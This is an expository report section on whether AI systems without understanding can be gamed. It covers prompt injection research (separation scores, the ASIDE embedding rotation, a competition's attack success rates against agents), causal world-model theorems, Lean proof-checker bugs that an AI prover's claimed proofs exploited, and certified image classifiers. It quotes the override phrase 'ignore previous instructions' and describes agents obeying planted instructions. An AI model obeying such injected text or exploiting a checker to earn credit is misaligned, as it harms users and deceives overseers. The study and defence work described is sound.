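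In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers not to expect the fix for SQL injection to work for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Researchers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but this adds a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

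### What a fast-food worker knows

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, put more weight on the model's poor grasp of its situation. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay for IEEE Spectrum, they imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, which the worker would refuse to do.

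Schneier and Raghavan argue that people weigh several layers of context: what they see and hear (perceptual), who is asking (relational), and what is appropriate in a given role (normative). Sometimes one layer outweighs another. A restaurant worker may follow the rules although a customer is shouting, or obey a manager's order while believing that it breaks the rules. Schneier and Raghavan also describe an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, and the worker can always ask the boss.

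A human reviewer who found one of the hidden messages could use all three layers to judge it. The sentence is out of place in a scientific paper, it comes from the author and not the editor, and authors are not supposed to dictate their own reviews. On Schneier and Raghavan's account, a language model reduces these layers to similarities between pieces of text. A chatbot will say no if asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money, but it can't reliably tell whether it is actually serving at the restaurant or only discussing a hypothetical one. They add that companies train models to please users and to give an answer instead of admitting ignorance. Training also concentrates on average cases, they say, while security depends on unusual ones.

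The essay reports no experiments. Schneier and Raghavan concede that people are fooled all the time, sometimes even at the drive-through, and that scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. They blame training for the models' overconfidence and eagerness to please, and engineering for the missing interruption reflex.

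They are less consistent about whether a solution exists. They call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but in the next paragraph they say they don't know whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted inputs through the same channel could ever be immune. The second statement is easier to defend. It is also close to David C's view, since they identify the shared channel as a possible cause.

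### Measuring the boundary

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the missing boundary into something researchers can measure. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x an unrelated request, which they call a probe. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

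D measures how much two outputs differ, and E is the average over many examples. The probe is part of the data for the first output, so the model should only process it, and part of the instruction for the second, so the model should carry it out. A model that joined its two inputs into one would receive the same text both times and score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers used probes whose answers are easy to recognize in the output. In one example, the model has to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. To get the practical score, the researchers take the cases in which the model answers the probe when it is in the instruction, and calculate the share of these in which the model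 does not answer when the probe is in the data.

Nine models, now old, scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent. The more capable model in a family usually did worse. GPT-4, for instance, scored 20.8 percent, while GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 percent. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models ignored the planted instructions because they could not manage two tasks at once, in which case their higher scores would reflect limited ability rather than better judgement.

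These scores are somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers put the data where the user's message normally goes, and companies train models to answer users. When the researchers stated clearly in the prompt which part was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3 percent, although it still answered hundreds of probes. GPT-4 had also helped to write the test, which may have given it an advantage. Further training raised the average score of the seven other models from 37.5 to 95.5 percent but made them less useful, because they then carried out only 50 percent of the probes that really were instructions, down from 67.8 percent.

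A later method builds the boundary between commands and data into the model. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and an ordinary model uses the same list whether the token belongs to a command or a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) groups the numbers for every data token into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "send" in an email then enters the model in a different form from "send" in a user's request.

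The researchers compared this with ordinary models that had only written markers and a prompt explaining them. All the models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and none had been trained to resist attacks. On two sets of tests with planted instructions, the attacks' average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent for text and from 15.3 to 8.8 percent for code. On two harder sets, it fell from about 45 percent to 28 percent on one and 36 percent on the other. When the researchers gave the planted words the form reserved for instructions, a model obeyed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was evidently responsible for much of the improvement.

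That is good evidence that the missing boundary is a cause of prompt injection. It is not the only cause, since the models with a boundary still obeyed many planted instructions.

### Do better models resist better?

If models obey planted instructions because they understand context poorly, models that understand more should obey fewer of them. But if the cause is the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, even very capable models will keep obeying some. Protection will then have to come from separate channels for instructions and data, or from limits on what a model may do.

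These predictions are hard to test cleanly. Researchers mostly compare models by size or general ability, which differ from the ability to identify who is speaking, and companies also train newer models to resist known attacks. Greater ability might also have opposing effects. *CoDeL* (2026) conjectures that larger models would detect sooner when a request departs from their task, but might also be more likely to follow a plausible request because they are better at following instructions. Its experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the conjecture remains untested.

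The largest set of results comes from a public competition that involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them released in 2025. The models were working as agents, able to take actions such as editing files or operating a website. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

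Models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions were slightly harder to fool, but the correlation between score and attack success was only −0.31 and could easily be due to chance. Resistance rose with ability within Anthropic's Claude family, but often not between companies. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had about the same science score, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for resistance than its general ability.

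The rates are hard to translate into everyday risk. Contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, which real attackers usually cannot do, so a single real attempt would probably succeed less often. But even a low rate per attempt leaves a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. Contestants eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

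Results for newer models are mixed too. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, planted instructions succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average. The rate fell from 26.3 percent for GPT-5 to 12.6 percent for its successor GPT-5.4, but the small and much less capable GPT-5-Nano did better than both, at 8.4 percent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had one of the highest rates, 41.9 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched GPT-5-Nano's 8.4 percent, but its score on its assigned work fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent under attack. Models were also no safer, on the whole, when the task concerned security. People would probably be more careful there, so this result fits Schneier and Raghavan's claim that models make poor use of normative context.

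A model's size does not reliably predict how often attacks succeed either. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared small models and found success rates of 47.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 42.5 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one, and 27.1 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes research in which agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection of attacks may contain many copies of the same one. The Go programs had a similar problem, since they learned to handle only the losing positions they had seen.

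These results suggest that general progress alone won't make prompt injection go away. Understanding may still matter, because a model can be good at science but bad at judging who has authority over it. None of the models in the competition had a strict boundary, so its absence alone cannot explain why some are so much easier to fool than others.

Even a strict boundary would not be enough for a general assistant. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues give an example with no attacker, in which a user asks a model to summarise some emails. In one of them, a co-worker named Daniel asks for a reply confirming that he got through. The model replies, although its instructions forbid it to act on requests in emails. That was a mistake, but replying would have been right if the user had said "deal with my emails". The assistant would then have to decide which requests in its data the user would want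 carried out, which takes the kind of judgement Schneier and Raghavan describe.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that someone will fool the model. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after a security flaw in which a program with special privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has none. He favours a rule that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, so the protection does not depend on what the model understands.

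Such limits make an assistant less useful, and Schneier and Raghavan accept a similar tradeoff. They think an agent can be at most two of fast, smart and secure. For the drive-through, they would choose a system trained narrowly on food orders and would have it pass everything else to a manager.

Limiting a model's permissions does little to protect peer review, because a model needs no special privileges to write a flattering report. Lin wants journals to screen submissions for hidden instructions. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, since attackers can always reword them. But a journal could instead look for any text that is invisible on the page, which an honest paper has little reason to contain. This filter would not need to understand the text. An author could get past it by making the instructions visible, but then anyone who read the paper would see them too.

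## Must a system that copes with change have a causal model?

A filter that looks for invisible text protects peer review against one trick. A system that copes with many kinds of manipulation would need knowledge that the filter lacks, and a case with only two variables shows what kind of knowledge that is.

The software company in the earlier example screens applicants by their open-source contributions. Suppose its records show whether each past applicant turned out to be skilled (Y = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether they had a long list of contributions (X = 1 if so, 0 if not). Half the applicants were skilled, and X matched Y 90 percent of the time.

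| | Skilled (Y = 1) | Unskilled (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Long list (X = 1) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Short list (X = 0) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If skill causes contributions, half of all people are skilled, and 90 percent of them build up a long list of contributions, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. If contributing causes skill, half of all people build up a long list, and 90 percent of those become skilled, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Both explanations produce exactly this table, so collecting more records of the same kind would never show which is right.

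Suppose the local colleges start to require contributions, so every applicant has a long list. The share of skilled applicants stays at 0.5 if skill causes contributions, but rises to 0.9 if contributing causes skill.

Suppose a skilled hire is worth 1 to the company, an unskilled hire costs it 2, and turning someone away costs nothing. If a share p of the applicants is skilled, each hire is worth p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, so hiring pays only when p is above 2/3. The company should hire when p = 0.9, because it gains 0.7 per hire, but should stop when p = 0.5, because it loses 0.5 per hire. Before the colleges acted, hiring everyone with a long list was the best rule under either story, and the company could not tell from its success with that rule which story was true.

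### What robust agents must know

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system needs causal knowledge to make good decisions across a sufficiently wide range of changes. Nobody gives neural networks a causal model, yet they adapt to many tasks. If a network makes good decisions across such a range, it must have learned that causal knowledge itself.

Their causal models have two parts. The first is a graph with no loops, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The second gives the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of values of its direct causes. An intervention that forces X to be 1 deletes the arrows into X.

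The agent in the theorem observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the world. Its policy is its rule for choosing a decision from what it observes. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility, and an agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls below that.

The changes are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value, v → f(v). The rule may fix the value, add a constant to it, or swap 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt exclude rules that make one variable depend on another because stating them requires already knowing part of the graph. If Y causes X, for example, a rule that makes Y depend on X would create a loop. A mixture carries out several local interventions with set probabilities, as when a training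 scheme makes a random third of applicants skilled and leaves the others unchanged.

The main theorem is that, for almost all decision tasks, the agent's optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. This includes variables the agent never observes.

"Almost all" here means that if we drew a task's probabilities and utilities at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a variable that affects how widely another one varies but not its average, in a task where only the average matters.

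The theorem also requires that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the world that its utility depends on, and that no single policy is best in every environment, because an agent with such a policy would not need to know anything about its surroundings.

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents whose regret is at most δ under every change. Each probability P′ in the recovered model then satisfies

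|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ)

where P is the true probability, γ(0) = 0, and γ grows in proportion to δ as long as δ is small. Weak causal links may drop out of the recovered graph altogether. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to find a policy with low regret.

Throughout, the agent knows which change has taken place. An agent that has to discover the change for itself has a harder task, so it needs at least the same knowledge. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that is new to her. She can't experiment on them to relearn her job. To judge who is at most risk, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

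People have claimed something similar since 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". But Richens and Everitt point out that the paper's theorem shows only that some optimal controller chooses its actions as a fixed function of the system's state, and such a function can be trivial.

### Finding where the decision switches

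The proof gives a method for inferring the causal model from the agent's decisions, and the hiring case is simple enough to work through. Suppose we know the payoffs but can't see the company's records. We can only announce a change and watch whether the company hires. We want to find p, the share of applicants who would be skilled if everyone had a long list.

We announce that everyone has a long list, and the company hires, so p must be above 2/3. To find the exact value, we announce a mixture. With probability q, everyone has a long list and skill is whatever it would then naturally be. With probability 1 − q, everyone has a long list and nobody is skilled. The chance that an applicant is skilled is now qp, so the company goes on hiring only while qp is above 2/3. We lower q from 1 until the decision switches. At that point

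p = 2 / (3q)

If the switch comes at q = 0.74, then p is 0.9.

If the company had refused to hire at the start, we would have mixed in a world where everyone is skilled. The chance of skill would then be qp + (1 − q), and a switch at q = 2/3 would show that p is 0.5. We then repeat the procedure with everyone's list forced to be short. Contributions affect skill if p is 0.9 for long lists and 0.1 for short ones, but not if it is 0.5 for both.

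An agent with a little regret switches at slightly the wrong point, which makes our estimate of p slightly wrong, so the error in the estimate grows with the regret.

For larger models, the proof works backwards from the utility, first recovering the variables that affect it directly, then the causes of those variables, and so on. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. To keep control of an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must take into account how the outcome's direct causes affect it, how earlier causes affect those direct causes, and so on back through the causal chain.

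The result also limits what any training method can achieve. In the hiring case, no method that learns only from the company's records can guarantee good decisions after every change, because the records don't show the direction of the arrow. Extra assumptions or other kinds of data can help. Suppose a training scheme makes all the applicants skilled. If skill causes contributions, their lists of contributions will get longer. Otherwise the lists will stay the same. The company could learn the direction from the new lists alone if it knew about the scheme.

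### Agents that act, and agents with many goals

The condition that decisions don't affect the world suits classifiers, since labelling a picture doesn't change what it shows, but it rules out most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the theorem without this condition.

An earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes an agent that runs a sprinkler and wants the grass wet without wasting water. Its decision to turn on the sprinkler affects the state of the grass, which is part of what it cares about. The method again looks for switch points. In one calculation, a switch at q = 5/7 reveals a hidden probability of 0.7. But this version needs perfectly optimal policies, and whoever applies it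 must already know the utility function, the variables immediately around the decision, and how the decision changes the variables it directly affects.

A related theorem is about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A world model, in their sense, is an approximation of those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of success at every goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

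√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, we give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it pursues. Suppose pushing a door opens it with some unknown probability. We let the agent choose between opening the door at most k times in n pushes and opening it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, so its choice switches when k is roughly the number of pushes in n that succeed. More pushes give a finer estimate of the probability, so the error shrinks as n grows.

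The guaranteed error shrinks slowly as goals get longer. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, goals of 51 steps guarantee an estimate within about 0.11. Guaranteeing an estimate within 0.01 would require goals of over 5,500 steps. The method did better than these worst-case guarantees in a small experiment, in which Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. Even so, the recovered probabilities had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

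The requirement does not apply to agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. This exception matters because the systems people usually try to game, such as essay scorers and spam filters, assess one item at a time and have no sequence of goals.

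A world model in this sense can also lack the causal knowledge needed in the hiring case. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities are usually consistent with either one causing the other. An agent can therefore learn to reach any goal in its usual environment without learning which variable affects the other, but it would need that information once someone started to manipulate one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

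### What the theorems prove about gaming

The theorem about robust agents implies that a system with no approximate causal model must do badly under some local change. This supports only the weak version of the conclusion drawn by critics of machine learning, because the theorem doesn't show how to find that change or bring it about.

A system can also resist a particular attack without a causal model. The theorem applies only to systems that succeed under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. ETS's detector, for instance, only had to cope with BABEL essays. Richens and Everitt expect that systems robust to a smaller set of changes have learned some causal knowledge, though less than the full model, but they do not prove how much.

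Having a causal model is not enough to prevent gaming either. In the converse theorem, the agent knows what has changed, but people who game a system usually try to hide what they are doing. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study agents that must plan while they work out what has changed, and show that the statistics before and after a change may not be enough to identify it. If a fair coin starts to land heads three-quarters of the time, someone may be turning half the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails.

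The same ambiguity would matter to the company. Suppose skill causes contributions, the company knows this, and the share of applicants with long lists rises from a half to three-quarters. If half the people with short lists padded them, 63 percent of those who now have long lists are skilled. If everyone with a short list padded it and half of those with long lists shortened theirs, only 37 percent are. The second possibility is far-fetched here, but the share of long lists is the same in both cases, so the company would have to rule it out using what it knows about applicants.

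Even a company that knows exactly what happened may have little useful information about its applicants. If all the lists are long and skill causes contributions, the best policy is to hire nobody. The company then avoids being gamed, but it can no longer pick out the skilled half of its applicants.

A system may not use the causal model that we can extract from its behaviour. For example, the program LOOK-UP stores measured distances for falling objects. A physicist could estimate the strength of gravity from the table, but the program doesn't use that number. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this distinction, saying that their proof shows a world model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use". In the earlier paper, Richens and Everitt make a stronger claim, that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean learning a causal model.

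I think the bolder claim is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. There are infinitely many mixtures of interventions, so no finite table could list the right decision for each one. A system that gets them all right must compute its answers from something more compact, and a causal model is the obvious candidate. But the theorem determines only what the answers are, so we would have to look inside a particular network to find out how it produces them.

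A causal model would amount at most to functional understanding, whatever an inspection found. The proofs concern only decisions and their results, so someone who thinks that no program's states can mean anything to the program could still accept them in full.

### A route-finder that could not handle detours

Outside these proofs, researchers can test a system under only a few of the possible changes. One of the clearest cases involves a language model trained on taxi rides. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned trips in Manhattan into lists of directions such as "east, north, north". They trained networks to predict the next direction from the start, the destination and the turns so far. A street map is a world model in the sense of the theorem about general agents, because it shows where each turn leads. The networks were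 never given a map, so they had to infer the layout of 4,580 intersections from the rides.

On ordinary trips, the networks seemed to have done so. Nearly 100 percent of the turns they predicted were possible on the real streets, and they usually found the shortest route.

Vafa and colleagues explain why accuracy on single steps is poor evidence of a map. A version of Connect 4 could have columns 1,000 disks high and continue until the board is full. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns would rarely be full. To test whether a program knows the position, we have to look at longer sequences of moves.

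So the researchers used two tests that compare whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the network should accept the same onward routes after both. If they lead to different intersections, some onward route must be possible from only one of them, and the network should accept it only there. The taxi networks did badly. The researchers also reconstructed the map that best fitted a network's output, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets.

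They then forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the share of trips that still reached the destination along real streets, for one network trained on shortest routes and another trained on random wandering.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
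| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The two networks were equally good on undisturbed trips, so an ordinary test could not have revealed which one would break down. Closing a few streets would be enough to defeat the network trained on shortest routes. The other network had seen rides that strayed all over the city, which is probably why it coped so much better. That fits Richens and Everitt's suggestion that training across many environments gives a system an incentive to learn how the world works.

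Even the detour test covers only the task the networks were trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up to this work, argues that this is too narrow, because people use large general-purpose models for new tasks. In its test, called an inductive bias probe, researchers repeatedly fit a model to small artificial datasets that are consistent with the true structure of a domain, then examine how it generalizes to new cases. For a taxi network, one such dataset might label a few rides by whether they end in a toll zone. A network that had learned the map should then give the same label to any two rides that end at the same intersection, whatever their routes. A network that relied on the last few turns instead would have no map it could reuse.

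A network can fail to complete a detour even when its map is right. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a harsher test, which forced the network to take the legal turn it rated least likely at three-quarters of the turns, on average, provided the destination stayed within reach. Of 10,000 rides, 63.6 percent arrived, 25.6 percent included an impossible turn and 10.7 percent stopped in the wrong place. A single forced turn did not immediately disrupt the network's internal record of its position, but repeated ones pushed rides far from their destinations and into long, unlikely sequences of turns, where that record grew weaker. Some rides may therefore have failed because the network lost track of its position, not because its map was wrong.

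## Can a system without understanding resist gaming, and can people with it be fooled?

The theorems on causal models apply to systems that cope with a very wide range of changes. Many useful systems have a much narrower job, and some of these are extremely hard to game even though they have no understanding. People understand a great deal and still fall for tricks. Both facts give us reason to doubt that understanding is what protects us, as critics of machine learning often assume.

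### Checking a proof without understanding it

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows, under fixed rules, from the definitions, the axioms and the results already proved. The kernel does not represent why a theorem matters or what anyone might use it for.

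People could game e-rater because long words are common in good essays but don't make an essay good. A formal proof, by contrast, is valid by definition if its steps obey the rules. So premise 2 of the critics' argument, that the pattern can occur without the quality, is false here. If the kernel works as designed and the axioms are consistent, anything it accepts follows from the axioms, whoever wrote the proof and whatever they hoped to gain.

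That guarantee covers only the formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is faithful. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Its automatic checkers checked about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of these collections and flagged 4,833 possible defects. In 398 cases, they also produced a mechanical demonstration of the fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Many of the versions overlap, so these figures are not error rates.

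Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something its author never intended. In one problem, the translated conditions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could get full credit for a trivial proof that had nothing to do with the original question. Other faults make a problem impossible to prove, which lowers a prover's score.

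AI systems now write formal statements as well as proofs. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted Lean library of statistical theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of the AI's own review. The AI kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements themselves were false. The failure to finish a proof gives some warning that a statement is false. There is no such warning when a statement is true but weaker than intended, because its proof can be completed.

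Attackers can also target the software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, relied on this bug. This kind of cheating can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards a prover whenever the checker reports success also rewards exploiting a bug in the checker.

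The kernel itself had two serious bugs in July 2026. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel. This bug did not affect comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. The second bug, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced six days later, did affect it. An independent checker called nanoda did not share the second bug but had previously had a different one, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes a developer as saying that the team had a fix an hour after the report, and that the fault lay in the program, not in Lean's underlying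 logic.

In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) presented a nonsensical proof of the theorem, which Lean marked as checked. This time the fault was outside the kernel, in a function that splits text.

A mathematician would have dismissed the Fermat proof, so understanding is a useful second check. But each of these bugs was fixed by correcting the code, without adding any understanding to the program.

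### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets a computer check who approved a message. In RSA, a widely used method, the signer publishes two numbers and keeps a third secret. Suppose the public numbers are 33 and 3, and the secret number is 7. To sign the message "4", the signer raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the power 3 and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid.

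If a forger changes the message to "5", the old signature no longer fits. The correct signature would be 14, but calculating it requires the secret number. With numbers this small, a forger can work out the secret number by factoring 33 into 3 times 11. Real keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

The software that checks the signature does the same arithmetic whatever the message says. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact message, provided that factoring is as hard as it seems, which nobody has proved. Attackers therefore usually steal the key or persuade its owner to sign something harmful, rather than try to break the arithmetic. The resulting signature is valid, even though the owner never meant to approve what was signed.

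### A guarantee for image classifiers

Lean's kernel and signature checkers did not learn from data, so critics of machine learning could reasonably set them aside. Classifiers with certified robustness are a closer test. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any image classifier f into a new one, g, by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking a vote:

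g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + noise

The noise changes each pixel value independently, by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the leading class to at least a share p₁ of the noisy copies and any other class to at most p₂. Then g provably gives the same answer for every picture closer to x than

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

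If σ is 0.5 and the vote is 90 percent "cat" to 10 percent "dog", R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64, and no change within that distance can change the answer from "cat" to "dog". An attacker who stays within it could change a single pixel value by 163 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, 100 values by 16 steps each, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by less than half a step.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little. With two classes, moving the cloud a distance d lowers the share of votes for "cat" from p to no less than

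Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

In the example, a change of 0.5 could lower the share from 90 to about 61 percent, which is still a majority, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to half. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger distance from the votes alone, because some classifier with the same votes would change its answer just beyond that distance.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. For each distance, the table gives the share of photographs the classifier got right with a certificate and the share it got right with no attacker.

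| Certified distance | Right and certified | Right on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger guarantees greatly reduce accuracy because they generally need more noise. A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the computer estimates the votes from a limited number of noisy copies, but the user can make this chance as small as she likes.

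The theorem holds no matter how f works. If f recognised cows entirely by the grass behind them, its answers could be certified just as easily. A certificate therefore shows only that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be certified too.

Attackers can still exceed the certified distance with a sticker, and pixel distance is a poor measure of what matters in a picture. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that if a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, the new X-ray may have very different pixel values from the old one, even though nothing medically relevant has changed.

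### Tests that cost too much to fake

The pass-mark scheme described earlier in the report worked only if gaming cost everyone the same. Other tests work because it doesn't. Suppose a job as an interpreter is worth 10 to each applicant, and the employer requires an hour of live conversation in the language. A fluent speaker can prepare at a cost of 2. Someone who barely knows the language would have to memorise thousands of phrases at a cost of 15, which is more than the job is worth. Economists call such a test a costly signal. It separates the two groups as long as

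cost to the able < value of passing < cost to the unable

Whoever runs the test needs to know these costs, but the scoring can be quite mechanical. Such a test guarantees only that faking is unprofitable at present. Faking becomes profitable again if someone offers to sit the test in an applicant's place for 5, or if the salary doubles. A translation program in an earpiece might cost next to nothing. The designer therefore has to keep finding out what the cheapest way to fake is.

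Each of these four methods resists some attacks without understanding, so the critics' general claim that anyone can game a system that lacks understanding is false as stated. But people who understood the problem chose what to check, and attackers turn to whatever those checks leave out. Nobody has written down formal rules for a good essay, as logicians have for proofs, so these methods offer little help to e-rater.

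### A machine with an answer for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that does not need such a narrow task. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations can fit into an hour-long test. He imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps basing the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line.

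The machine would always reply sensibly, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that none of the brilliance in his play is his own. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

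The machine looks like a counterexample to the claim that any system without understanding can be gamed. It has no understanding, but for an hour no judge could find a remark that made it talk nonsense.

Its size is the difficulty. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and supposes that 100 of them fit into an hour. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

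The machine can save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the sentences, that still leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ possible series of remarks. The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰ and the limit of what engineers can store at about 10²⁰ entries. On these figures, the machine could store replies to the judge's first sentence, which takes 10¹⁵ entries, but not to the second, which takes 10³⁰.

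Block anticipated this objection. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if a single exception is possible, however impractical. He also suggested ways to shrink the machine, such as limiting its vocabulary to 850 basic words, or combining a smaller table with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. He conceded that these changes only postpone the explosion in size.

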